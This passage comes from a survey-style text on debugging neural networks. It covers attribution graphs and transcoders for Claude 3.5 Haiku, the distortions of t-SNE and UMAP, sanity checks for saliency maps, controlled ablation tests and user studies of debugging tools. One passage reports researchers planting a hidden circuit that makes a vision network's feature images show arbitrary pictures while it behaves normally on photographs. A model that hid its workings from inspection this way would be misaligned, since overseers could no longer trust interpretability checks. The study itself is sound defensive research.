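In the layer described earlier, grass activates neuron 1, stripes activate neuron 2, and bicycle wheels activate both. When both neurons are active, the autoencoder could use a grass feature and a stripe feature, or a single wheel feature. The penalty is lower for one feature than for two, so the autoencoder tends to use the wheel feature. This is correct for a photograph of a bicycle but wrong for a tiger in a meadow, so the features can reproduce the network's mistake instead of revealing it.

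Sparse autoencoders also make it hard to see how one feature leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function such as ReLU. They therefore studied transcoders, which use a wider set of sparsely active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. An analyst can then follow features through the layer without tracking every neuron.

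In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extend this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and all later ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active.

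### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph shows how these features produced one particular token of the output. It resembles the datapaths of AEVis, but its nodes are features instead of feature maps. The tokens of the prompt are at one end and the possible outputs at the other. Each link has a strength:

link from feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's input is the sum of the strengths of all the links into it. Suppose one feature with an activation of 4 links to it with a weight of 0.5, and another with an activation of 3 links to it with a weight of −1. Its input is then 2 − 3 = −1, so it stays inactive. Ameisen and colleagues keep the sums this simple by holding some parts of the model, including all the attention weights, fixed at the values they had for the prompt being studied.

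Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also link directly to "Austin". To test the intermediate step, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

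A model can get a two-step question wrong even when it has the knowledge for both steps and no single component is faulty. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a model sometimes completes the first step too late. By then, the information has already passed the layer that holds the knowledge needed for the second step.

### A paper that Karpathy didn't write

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method on a wrong answer. When they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper introduced AlexNet, and Karpathy did not co-write it.

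The title is a reasonable guess for a paper by someone in his field, so the researchers wanted to know why the model had guessed at all. When they asked it to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their team, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

They had already studied this difference with a simpler question, about which sport a person plays. The model answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan, but for Michael Batkin, a name they used for an unknown person, it replied that it didn't know of a sports figure by that name. In the graphs, refusal appeared to be the default. Features that are active in any conversation with a user promote "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names promote them further. When a name is familiar, "known answer" features suppress both the "can't answer" features and the features for unfamiliar names.

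With invented numbers, "can't answer" might receive 5 from the conversation features and 2 from the unfamiliar name, for a total of 7. For Jordan, the conversation features still add 5, but the name adds nothing and the "known answer" features subtract 9, so the total is −4 and the refusal doesn't start.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly:

- Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
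- Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".
- Activating them for Batson made the model invent an answer.

In the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused to answer. They concluded that the model had recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly treated the question as one it could answer.

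According to this diagnosis, the model went wrong before it chose a title, so an analyst who looked only at the wrong title might have missed the fault. The diagnosis is also better supported than the one in the berry example, because the researchers tested the same mechanism in both directions and on several names.

However, Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features for Jordan was not enough to cause a refusal, contrary to what one would expect from the graph. They take these results to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism.

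Suppressing the features is not a repair either. It also disturbed the correct answer about Jordan, so doing it for every prompt would probably make the model refuse questions it can answer. A repair would have to make the features depend on whether the model can name one of Karpathy's papers, not just on whether it recognises his name.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successful ones, and even those describe only a small part of what the model did.

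One reason is that a transcoder doesn't reproduce the model's activations exactly. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model. The graph represents what the transcoder misses with error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs and no interpretation. In one representative graph, about 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, and the other 39 percent started at error nodes.

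When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder and left the transcoder's errors uncorrected, the model still produced the same next token for 50 percent of their test prompts. They had chosen only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly, with a confidence below 80 percent, so this figure doesn't cover wrong predictions. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* warns that error nodes often carry a substantial share of the influence, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts. A model is also more likely to make mistakes on such prompts, so graphs of its mistakes may be less complete than the published averages suggest.

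The software then removes the least important nodes to make the graph readable. In one example, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered a measure of completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered the measure to 0.58. Some loss is unavoidable because the full graph can have millions of links, but an analyst should check that the suspected cause isn't among the deleted nodes.

Attention is a larger gap. Because the method holds attention weights fixed, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Haiku answers correctly with "B". The graph traces the answer to the "B" in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945, the date next to that letter, was right. If the model had chosen the wrong letter,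 the graph probably wouldn't have explained the mistake either.

A graph can also miss errors caused by missing activity, because by default it includes only active features. In the Karpathy case, the model went wrong because the "can't answer" features were too weak. The researchers knew to look for them because they had compared known names with unknown ones. An analyst who started with the Karpathy prompt alone might never have noticed that the activity needed for a refusal was missing.

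A graph can be complete and still describe the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model whose computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same result.

The penalty on active features can encourage a cross-layer transcoder to leave out intermediate steps. Suppose a model gets from Dallas to Texas in one layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. A cross-layer Dallas feature can supply both layers' outputs by itself, so the transcoder avoids the penalty for a Texas feature. The graph would then show a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and an analyst might conclude that the model had memorised the answer. In Haiku, the Texas features did appear, and replacing them changed the answer as expected. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that,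 in real language models, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggest very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. Computing a graph with each kind is therefore a useful check before blaming a component.

### Displays for exploring features

Lindsey and colleagues found raw attribution graph data of little use without an interactive display. Their display lets an analyst follow links between features, read the passages that activate each one, and group related features under one label. They report that a trained user can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes when the method works, and has a clear overall picture within one or two hours. Testing that picture can take longer.

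Other researchers can now do the same with models whose weights are public. The package described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* computes a graph, displays it in a browser, and lets the user adjust feature values and see how the output changes. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

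*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a visual analytics system that starts from a concept, whereas an attribution graph starts from an output and works backwards. The analyst enters a concept, finds a sparse autoencoder that represents it, and browses the matching features. Other views show which inputs activate a feature and how the model's output changes when the analyst strengthens or weakens it. An analyst who suspected the rupee explanation could use it to look for currency features, check whether the letter-counting question activates them, and then weaken them to see whether the answer changes. But the system's stated purpose is to help people explore and validate concepts, and finding the right feature for "currency" is only the first step in explaining a miscount.

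Another difficulty is that one concept may correspond to many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word appears. Larger transcoders made the features even narrower. If an analyst switches off one currency feature and the answer stays wrong, the explanation may still be right, because related features could have the same effect.

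*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents Concept Explorer, which arranges large collections of features so that similar ones lie close together. The analyst can move from broad families of concepts down to single features. This makes it easier to gather all the features related to currency, for example, before testing them as a group. But similar features don't necessarily affect the output in the same way, so the analyst still has to switch them off and check how the output changes.

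## How can an analyst check that a suspected cause is the real one?

An analyst can test a suspected cause by, for example, switching off a group of currency features and checking whether the network then gives the right answer. But the suspicion usually comes from a display, and if the display is misleading, the analyst may spend a long time testing the wrong cause. Even when a test succeeds, several explanations may still be possible.

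### Projections distort sizes and distances

Projections like the one that showed a clump of red pandas among the koalas usually come from t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE uses a different distance scale around each point so that every point has roughly the same number of close neighbours, which the analyst sets with a parameter called perplexity. As a result, crowded regions expand in the picture and sparse ones shrink.

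Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, projected artificial data whose true arrangement they knew. One cluster was ten times as spread out as another, but the two looked about the same size. Another test had three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the values they tried showed the spacing well. So errors that form a tight clump in a t-SNE plot may not be close together in latent space, and a wide gap between trucks and automobiles in the plot doesn't show that the network separates them well.

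Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain why the pictures can't show how well separated clusters are. The reason lies in the formula for t-SNE's neighbour probabilities:

p(j given i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between points *i* and *j* in latent space, and σ_i is the scale around point *i*. Adding the same number to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between photographs of the same class and 9 between photographs of different classes, so that different classes are three times as far apart. After adding 100, the squared distances are 101 and 109 and the distances differ by only 4 percent, but t-SNE produces the same pictures as before.

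Tiny differences in the data can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues made several versions of a dataset with 200 almost equidistant points. The squared distances in any two versions differed by at most 1 percent, but the plots looked very different. In another experiment, 400 points in 2,000 dimensions formed two clear clusters in the plot until the researchers added one point at the average position. This point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared.

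t-SNE can also hide unusual points among ordinary ones. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest. Principal component analysis, a simpler linear projection, kept most of the fraudulent records separate. An analyst who looks for corrupted photographs among the isolated dots of a t-SNE plot could therefore miss them.

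Bergam and colleagues designed some of these datasets to mislead, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays clusters when they are sufficiently well separated. But misreadings are common in practice. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and report that practitioners frequently use these projections to study relationships between clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) describes the same habit.

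Rerunning a projection isn't enough to check that the patterns in it are real. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. For a dataset of circles, the number of apparent clusters changed between runs. For random points with no structure, the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, and both showed meaningless dense and sparse areas. The researchers therefore suggest adding a little random noise to the data before each run and taking each point's median position. Noise of 1 or 5 percent reduced the false structure without much effect on the usual quality measures. They haven't tested whether analysts draw better conclusions from the result.

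The analyst can also check the clump without a projection by finding each red panda's nearest neighbours among the original 1,690 activations. If most of those neighbours are koalas scattered across the projection, the clump is probably an artefact.

### Feature images can misrepresent a unit

NeuroInspect's synthetic pictures of bridges and saltshakers are a variant of the feature image, which activates a single unit as strongly as possible. The method relies on the assumption that whatever activates the unit in the synthetic picture also activates it in photographs.

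In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this assumption on InceptionV1. They chose units in the last layer because each one corresponds to a known class. For example, they fed the feature image for "cat" into the network and compared the activations it produced at every layer with those produced by cat photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

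In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that the feature image for "cat" resembled cat photographs about as little as a picture of a pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore seems to reach the "cat" output for the synthetic image largely through different computations than it uses for photographs.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic picture can have unusual edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the images should match in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. The experiment covers only feature images for output units, so feature images for hidden units might do better or worse.

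The researchers also showed that a network can produce completely false feature images while working normally. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 percent accuracy. Each output unit behaved as before on photographs but responded to something else on synthetic images, so its feature image could show any pattern the researchers chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

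Such a circuit is unlikely to arise by accident, but it works because a feature image shows only the input that activates a unit most, which reveals little about what causes lower activations. Suppose a unit reaches 100 on a strange synthetic texture but stays between 0 and 8 on photographs. Its feature image shows the texture, although the network's errors depend on what moves the unit between 0 and 8. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature images to explore, not to confirm, and always alongside real examples. Those examples should include photographs that activate the unit moderately, because the few that activate it most also reveal little about lower activations.

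### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the weights

A saliency map is a heatmap over a photograph that is meant to show which pixels influenced the prediction. A convincing outline of a red panda doesn't prove that the map does this, because an edge detector would draw the same outline without any information about the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test of whether the heatmaps used to explain a network's output depend on its weights. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a natural explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), which shows how sensitive the output is to each input. If the weights change, the explanation has to change too. The researchers therefore replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They randomized the whole network at once, each layer on its own, and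 the layers cumulatively, one after another.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the test showed some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that don't depend on the network's weights. Such maps can't help an analyst find a fault in what the network has learned.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized and stayed there as more layers were randomized. All the methods that leave gradients unmodified as they pass back through the network were sensitive to the randomization.

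However, the result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. When a photograph contains only one prominent object, almost any map will highlight it, so an analyst should use images with several prominent objects.

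Researchers have since applied weight randomisation to newer kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between the maps of a trained vision transformer and those of its randomised versions. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

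The same idea would work for HUDD, which groups errors by their heatmaps. If heatmaps from a network with random weights gave much the same clusters for the same pictures, the clusters would reflect how the pictures look and reveal little about what the trained network had learned.

### Patterns that appear by chance

An analyst who looks at enough versions of even an accurate display will find false leads. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions. With t-SNE's perplexity setting at 30, the plot spread the points out almost evenly, but at 2 it showed dramatic clusters. They point out that someone adjusting the perplexity to bring out structure might mistake such clusters for a real finding.

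Suppose any one view has a 5 percent chance of showing a striking pattern by accident. If an analyst looks at 20 independent views, the chance of at least one such pattern is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Views of the same errors overlap, so the real figure will differ, but an analyst who tries many layers, classes and settings should expect some false patterns. Linked displays make false patterns more likely because each new view takes only a second.

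An analyst can divide the errors at random before starting, look for a pattern in one half, and check whether it also appears in the other. The analyst can also use a lineup, in which software makes 19 copies of the scatterplot, randomly shuffles the "wrong" and "correct" marks in each, and mixes in the real plot. If the errors don't cluster, a colleague who hasn't seen the data has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. A correct pick would show that the errors cluster, but not what causes them to.

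### From a hypothesis to a repair

Once a pattern has survived these checks, the analyst can test whether it points to a cause. For the red pandas, a full test would have six steps:

1. State a hypothesis that could be wrong. "The network struggles with foliage" is too vague. "This filter responds to leaves and makes the network mistake red pandas in trees for koalas" is specific enough.
2. Predict which errors should change. Here, mistakes on red pandas in trees should become rarer, while mistakes on red pandas on the ground should stay about the same. The analyst should write this down before seeing any results.
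3. Intervene on the suspected cause and leave everything else alone.
4. Do the same to matched controls, which are parts of the network that resemble the suspect but that the hypothesis doesn't blame.
5. Repair the suspected cause, for example by adding training photographs.
6. Compare the old and repaired networks on fresh photographs.

Many of the case studies described so far omit the fourth step. Without it, an analyst can't tell whether the suspected filter matters or whether switching off any filter would have had a similar effect. Good control filters come from the same layer as the suspected filter and have similar average activations and outgoing weights. If the suspected filter is very active and the controls are nearly inactive, the comparison shows only that active filters matter more than inactive ones.

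### An invented case with twenty controls

In an invented example, a network makes 120 errors on its validation photographs, and in 80 of them it mistakes a red panda for a koala. When the analyst switches off the suspected leaf filter, these 80 mistakes fall to 30, while other errors rise from 40 to 45. The analyst then switches off each of 20 matched filters in turn, and the number of red pandas mistaken for koalas stays between 74 and 83.

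Disabling the suspected filter removed 50 of these mistakes, while disabling the best of the 20 controls removed six. If the suspected filter were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of giving the largest drop in mistakes, and a gap this wide makes luck even less likely. The analyst can reasonably conclude that the trained network depends on this filter when it makes this mistake, and that general damage to the layer doesn't explain the improvement.

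This conclusion holds only if the analyst chose the suspect beforehand. If the analyst switched off all 200 filters in the layer and then named the best one as the suspect, its lead over 20 others would be much less surprising. The analyst would then need to test that filter again on different photographs.

Even with this result, the filter might detect grey fur or rough bark instead of leaves. The analyst can compare the written prediction with the photographs whose classifications changed. If the 80 mistakes included plenty of red pandas on the ground, but nearly all the corrected ones were in trees, the leaf hypothesis would gain support. If the corrections were spread evenly across both settings, the filter would still matter, but the leaf explanation would be wrong.

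The filter may not distinguish between photographs at all. Suppose it outputs 6 on every photograph and its weight for "koala" is 0.5, so it adds 3 to every koala score. Setting its output to zero makes the network less likely to answer "koala" whatever the picture shows, which would reduce this confusion and probably cause mistakes on real koalas. The analyst can replace the output with its average instead of zero. This changes nothing for a constant filter, so if the confusion still falls to 30, the variation in the filter's output matters.

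The totals can hide changes in individual predictions. A net rise of five in other errors could mean that the network made 20 new mistakes and corrected 15 old ones. It may also have changed its label for some red pandas from "koala" to another wrong class. The analyst should compare the predictions for each photograph with and without the filter. The analyst should also record the other errors for the controls, since a rise of five may be normal when any filter in the layer is missing.

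The test also doesn't show where the fault began. If the cause is a lack of training images showing red pandas in trees, deleting the filter treats only a symptom, and 30 of the mistakes remain.

An analyst could test for this gap by training one version of the network with extra photographs of red pandas in trees and another with extra photographs of them on the ground, then comparing the results. Training starts from random weights, so the analyst would need to train several copies of each version. If five copies trained with the tree photographs made between 20 and 34 of these mistakes, and five trained with the ground photographs made between 61 and 77, the difference would be hard to attribute to the starting weights.

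The analyst should also test the original network on the new photographs. The analyst probably investigated this confusion because it was the most frequent, and the highest of many error counts is often partly due to chance. The same network might make only 70 such mistakes on a new set of the same size, and the analyst could wrongly credit the repair for the difference. It also helps to collect the new photographs from another source, such as a different zoo, because photographs from the original source may have the same gaps as the original collection.

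### Redundancy, compensation and joint causes

Suppose instead that switching off the suspected filter had left the confusion at 79, well within the range of the controls. The filter could still be a cause, because the network may contain a second one that does the same job. If two leaf filters each add 2 to the koala score, and adding 1 is enough to make the network answer "koala", the analyst would have to switch off both to correct the mistake.

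Testing every pair of filters is rarely a good solution. A layer of 64 filters has 2,016 pairs, so some would appear to be the cause by chance. Instead, the analyst can use a display such as DeepEyes' Filter Map to find a group of filters with similar responses, then switch off the whole group. As a control, the analyst should also switch off other groups of the same size.

Other units can also compensate for the missing one. Khakzar and colleagues showed that removing a negative input can switch on a silent neuron. If the leaf filter had been keeping such a unit silent, the unit may now supply the same evidence for "koala", leaving the prediction unchanged even though the filter had been responsible for it. To detect this, the analyst can look for units that become active after the ablation, hold them at their original values, and run the photographs again.

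An error may also require two faults at once. Perhaps the network counts leaves as evidence for "koala", but would still recognise a red panda if low resolution didn't blur the rings on its tail. If removing the leaf filter corrects 50 of the 80 mistakes and retraining with larger images corrects 55, then at least 25 mistakes can be corrected by either change alone, because 50 and 55 add up to 25 more than 80. The blame for those mistakes can't sensibly be divided into percentages. Both faults are root causes, and the developer can choose the easier repair or the one with fewer side effects. To see how the faults interact, the analyst has to test four versions of the network: the original, one with each change, and one with both.

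### Few systems support these checks

La Rosa and colleagues found that only six of the 67 systems in their 2023 survey supported verification as well as exploration. One of the six was Seq2Seq-Vis, the translation tool in which the analyst forced the missing word "dark". The survey also divides the systems by what users can change:

| What users can change | Systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing, although they can navigate, select and filter | 37 |
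| The input, for example by erasing part of an image | 20 |
| The model's internals, such as activations or attention weights | 10 |

Eight of the ten systems in the last row explain which parts of an input influenced a prediction. The survey lists none that displays what neurons have learned. An analyst who found a suspicious filter with such a display would therefore have needed separate code to switch the filter off. Only 23 of the 67 papers made their source code public, which makes it harder for others to add the missing tests.

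These figures describe the software, not everything researchers did with it. Blocks is among the 37 systems that the survey lists as allowing no changes, but its developers still tested their suspicion about colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Some newer tools for language models let users change feature values directly, which makes a first intervention much quicker. The analyst still has to choose matched features and repeat the change on them.

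## Do these systems help people find causes?

Testing a possible cause takes time, so it helps if the analyst tests the right one first. Even a system that can't switch off filters could be valuable if it leads people to the cause more often, or sooner, than the tools they already use. Researchers can check this by asking some people to use the system to look for a known fault and others to look without it.

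### How researchers evaluated 67 systems

Few of them have done this. In their 2023 survey, La Rosa and colleagues distinguish five kinds of evaluation, and some papers used more than one.

| Evaluation | Papers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | 31 | The system's own authors demonstrate it |
| Case study | 24 | Experts work on a problem, and the paper describes what they discover |
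| Case study with feedback | 11 | Participants use the system on a specific case, usually with real data, and comment on it |
| User study with feedback | 16 | Participants think aloud while they solve set tasks, then give their opinions |
| Quantitative user study | 5 | Participants use the system and answer a questionnaire, and the paper reports numbers |

A usage scenario was the only evaluation for 24 of the 67 systems. According to the survey, five more papers combined a usage scenario with another kind of evaluation. That makes 29, but the total in the table is 31, and the survey doesn't explain the difference.

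A usage scenario shows that someone can use the display to diagnose an error. But that person helped design the display, chose the example and may have known the answer in advance. Researchers also have little reason to report failed attempts.

In a case study, someone other than the developers uses the system, though often a close colleague, such as one of the experts who helped design CNNVis. *DeepTracker* (2018), on a system for following a network's training, concludes that positive feedback from collaborating experts and an internal workshop validates the system's usefulness and effectiveness. Those experts could judge whether the displays made sense to them, but not whether they would have found the same things without the system. The paper leaves "the gap between finding patterns and accelerating CNN training" to future work.

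A user study without a comparison has a similar weakness. Spinner and colleagues write that their use cases and user study prove iNNspector's effectiveness, but the user study had four participants and no comparison group. Reporting numbers doesn't solve the problem by itself, because under the survey's definition a study could count as quantitative even if it reported only average satisfaction ratings.

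If the code is public, other researchers can run the missing comparisons. Of the 67 systems, 23 provided code. Three members of the survey team tried it and decided by majority vote how easy each system was to use. Four were difficult because of poor documentation. The other 19 were easy to use, and their results were easy to reproduce, so an outsider could readily repeat the demonstrations for fewer than three in ten systems. La Rosa and colleagues call for benchmarks with fixed data and tasks to make systems easier to compare.

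### Eighteen developers and a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) created a problem of this kind for *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They trained a network to recognise ten bird species on deliberately flawed data. Every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photograph did, so the network made visible mistakes on test photographs that showed the woodpecker without one. The training photographs of pine grosbeaks showed the red males, so the network often mistook the yellow females for American goldfinches.

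Other faults produced no mistakes. The network had learned to recognise hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them. This worked on the test photographs because they also showed water.

All 18 participants had experience with machine learning. Seven had developed computer vision models for more than four years, five had done so for less time, and six had built at most one. In a one-hour session, each had to decide whether the network was ready for release and what to improve. They could click a cell of a confusion matrix to compare photographs and saliency maps for two species. The interface also listed the features that the network seemed to use for each species, let participants search for a feature such as "cactus", and described how experts recognise each bird.

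The researchers gave participants one point for each fault with a suitable correction and half a point for each fault without one. On average, participants found 3.5 faults with corrections, and some experienced participants found seven. But these scores don't measure unaided discovery, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with participants after letting them explore freely. Their charts also omit three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults. These three had a different idea of debugging. For example, one was interested only in a kind of mistake that the interface didn't cover.

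The study by Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group. They argue that the variety of explanations encouraged people to check their hypotheses, which most participants in their preparatory interviews had not done. But those interviews were about a hypothetical room classifier, so both the task and the tools were different.

The faults that people missed are more informative than the average score. Participants rarely thought to look for faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them. Some found one by accident while studying a mistake, when they noticed that the saliency maps for correctly classified birds also highlighted the background. Rare mistakes were also hard to explain. The network classified a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both experienced, suggested a plausible cause. The others said they needed more examples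 to compare.

Some participants also found causes that weren't there. One decided after a few photographs that the network relied too much on colour for most species, then looked at other species only to confirm this, without working out which colours caused trouble or searching for other faults. Others assumed that the features highlighted in correctly classified photographs must be the right ones, so they dismissed any different features in misclassified photographs as irrelevant. This reasoning would make the cactus look like a legitimate feature in the woodpecker's case.

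### How developers work without such a system

For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who had each worked for at least three years in industry or public organisations. Four had little experience with computer vision. The researchers described a network, supposedly built by an intern, that was meant to help blind people identify rooms. They gave participants its accuracy, its confusion matrix and some example photographs, then asked them what they would do before releasing it.

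The scenario included an obvious reason to expect failures, since the intern had collected bright, professional pictures from the web, whereas blind users would photograph their own homes with ordinary cameras. Only two participants, both experienced, worried that the network might fail on pictures that differed from its training data in this way. Six considered that the network might make mistakes with high confidence. Many focused on the errors in the confusion matrix, and one explained, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore."

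Experienced participants usually began by trying other architectures and checking simple statistics of the data. They then looked at training settings and how the photographs had been processed, and studied the content of the photographs last. Less experienced participants tended to start with the data because they knew more about it, and some wrongly assumed that better data could fix every failure.

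Most participants would test an idea by changing the network or its data, retraining the network and checking whether the results improved. Only three described a more direct test. One suspected that a network associated white with kitchens, and proposed covering everything in a photograph that wasn't white to see whether the probability of "kitchen" rose. This is quicker than retraining and gives a clearer result.

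The participants hardly used tools from research. They mentioned saliency maps, and one also mentioned t-SNE, but they typically did not mention more specialised methods. Some used saliency maps as a final check before release or to show clients which parts of the input influenced the network's output. Both uses were for reassurance, and a map chosen to reassure a client is unlikely to expose a fault.

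Nobody could run the network discussed in these interviews, so the interviews record only what people said they would do. People might have tested their ideas more carefully, or less carefully, under pressure to solve a real problem. The preparatory interviews for the bird study may be the same interviews, since there were also 18 of them and they also concerned a classifier of rooms. If so, the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

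### Umlaut and its six planted bugs

Schoop (2022) reports a controlled comparison involving Umlaut, a debugging tool for programs written with Keras, a library for building neural networks, in *Exploratory and Explanatory Tools for ML Application Development*. A developer adds a few lines to the program, and Umlaut checks it for common errors before training and after each pass through the training data. A web page displays loss and accuracy curves, a timeline of detected errors, and explanations with suggested corrections. Clicking on an error marks the relevant part of the curves, and some errors link to the suspected line of code.

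Fifteen people, 14 of them graduate students, tried Umlaut. They were familiar with machine learning but weren't experts. Each debugged two short programs that trained a small network on CIFAR-10, one with Umlaut and one without. Schoop varied both the order of the programs and which one came with Umlaut, so that differences in difficulty or practice wouldn't favour the tool. Participants had 15 minutes per program and could search the web in both conditions.

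Each program contained three bugs, and neither produced an error message from Python. All six bugs match checks that Umlaut performs:

| Program | Planted bug | Effect on accuracy | Umlaut's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No softmax before the loss | No better than chance | Softmax is missing |
| A | Dropout rate of 0.8 | Medium loss | Dropout rate is above 0.5 |
| A | Pixel values from 0 to 255 | Small loss | Inputs lie outside −1 to 1 |
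| B | Learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001 | No better than chance | Learning rate is outside the usual range |
| B | No ReLU between layers | Medium loss | Activation function is missing |
| B | Validation images taken from the training set | Small loss | Validation accuracy is suspiciously high |

Dropout randomly disables neurons during training to prevent overfitting. A rate of 0.8 disables 80 percent of them, and Schoop notes that people often confuse the share to drop with the share to keep. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. A negative rate moves them in the direction that increases the loss.

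With Umlaut, participants found an average of 2.8 of the three bugs and fixed 2.5, compared with 1.8 found and 1.5 fixed without it. A difference this large in the number found would be unlikely if the tool had no effect (p = 0.004). The number found also varied less among participants with the tool (standard deviation 0.4) than without it (1.1).

This is good evidence that a correct warning helps people find and fix an error. It is much weaker evidence that Umlaut helps with causes its designers didn't anticipate. A fairer test of general debugging would include some bugs that Umlaut doesn't check for, such as a batch of wrong labels. It would also include some false warnings, since the checks are rules of thumb and can be wrong for a particular program. If participants trusted a false warning and changed correct code, that would count against the tool.

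The comparison also doesn't show how much the visual display helped. Umlaut combines automatic checks, written advice and linked curves, and the advice may have produced most of the benefit. Schoop could have tested this by giving a third group the same error messages in plain text.

### DeepDebugger's smaller gains

Yang and Lin (2023) report more modest results in *DeepDebugger*. Their time-travelling debugger lets a developer move back and forth through a network's training. *DeepVisualInsight* (2022) describes an earlier tool of this kind for image classifiers. It shows how the network's representation of the images and the boundaries between classes change with each pass through the data. Based on a case study, the paper says the tool has "good potential" for debugging, but a case study can't show how much time the tool saves.

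DeepDebugger also uses the developer's feedback to recommend training examples to examine. Yang and Lin found that the system could tolerate mistakes in 3, 5 or 10 percent of this feedback. They then asked 16 people to complete two debugging tasks. The recommendations helped participants either finish in 18.1 percent less time or perform 20.3 percent better.

If a task takes half an hour without help, an 18.1 percent saving is about five and a half minutes, which would be worthwhile for someone who debugs networks every day. But people differ greatly in how quickly they debug, so one or two unusually slow people among 16 participants could strongly affect an average. Repeating the study with more participants would give a better idea of whether the saving is closer to one minute or ten.

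### Why the results differ

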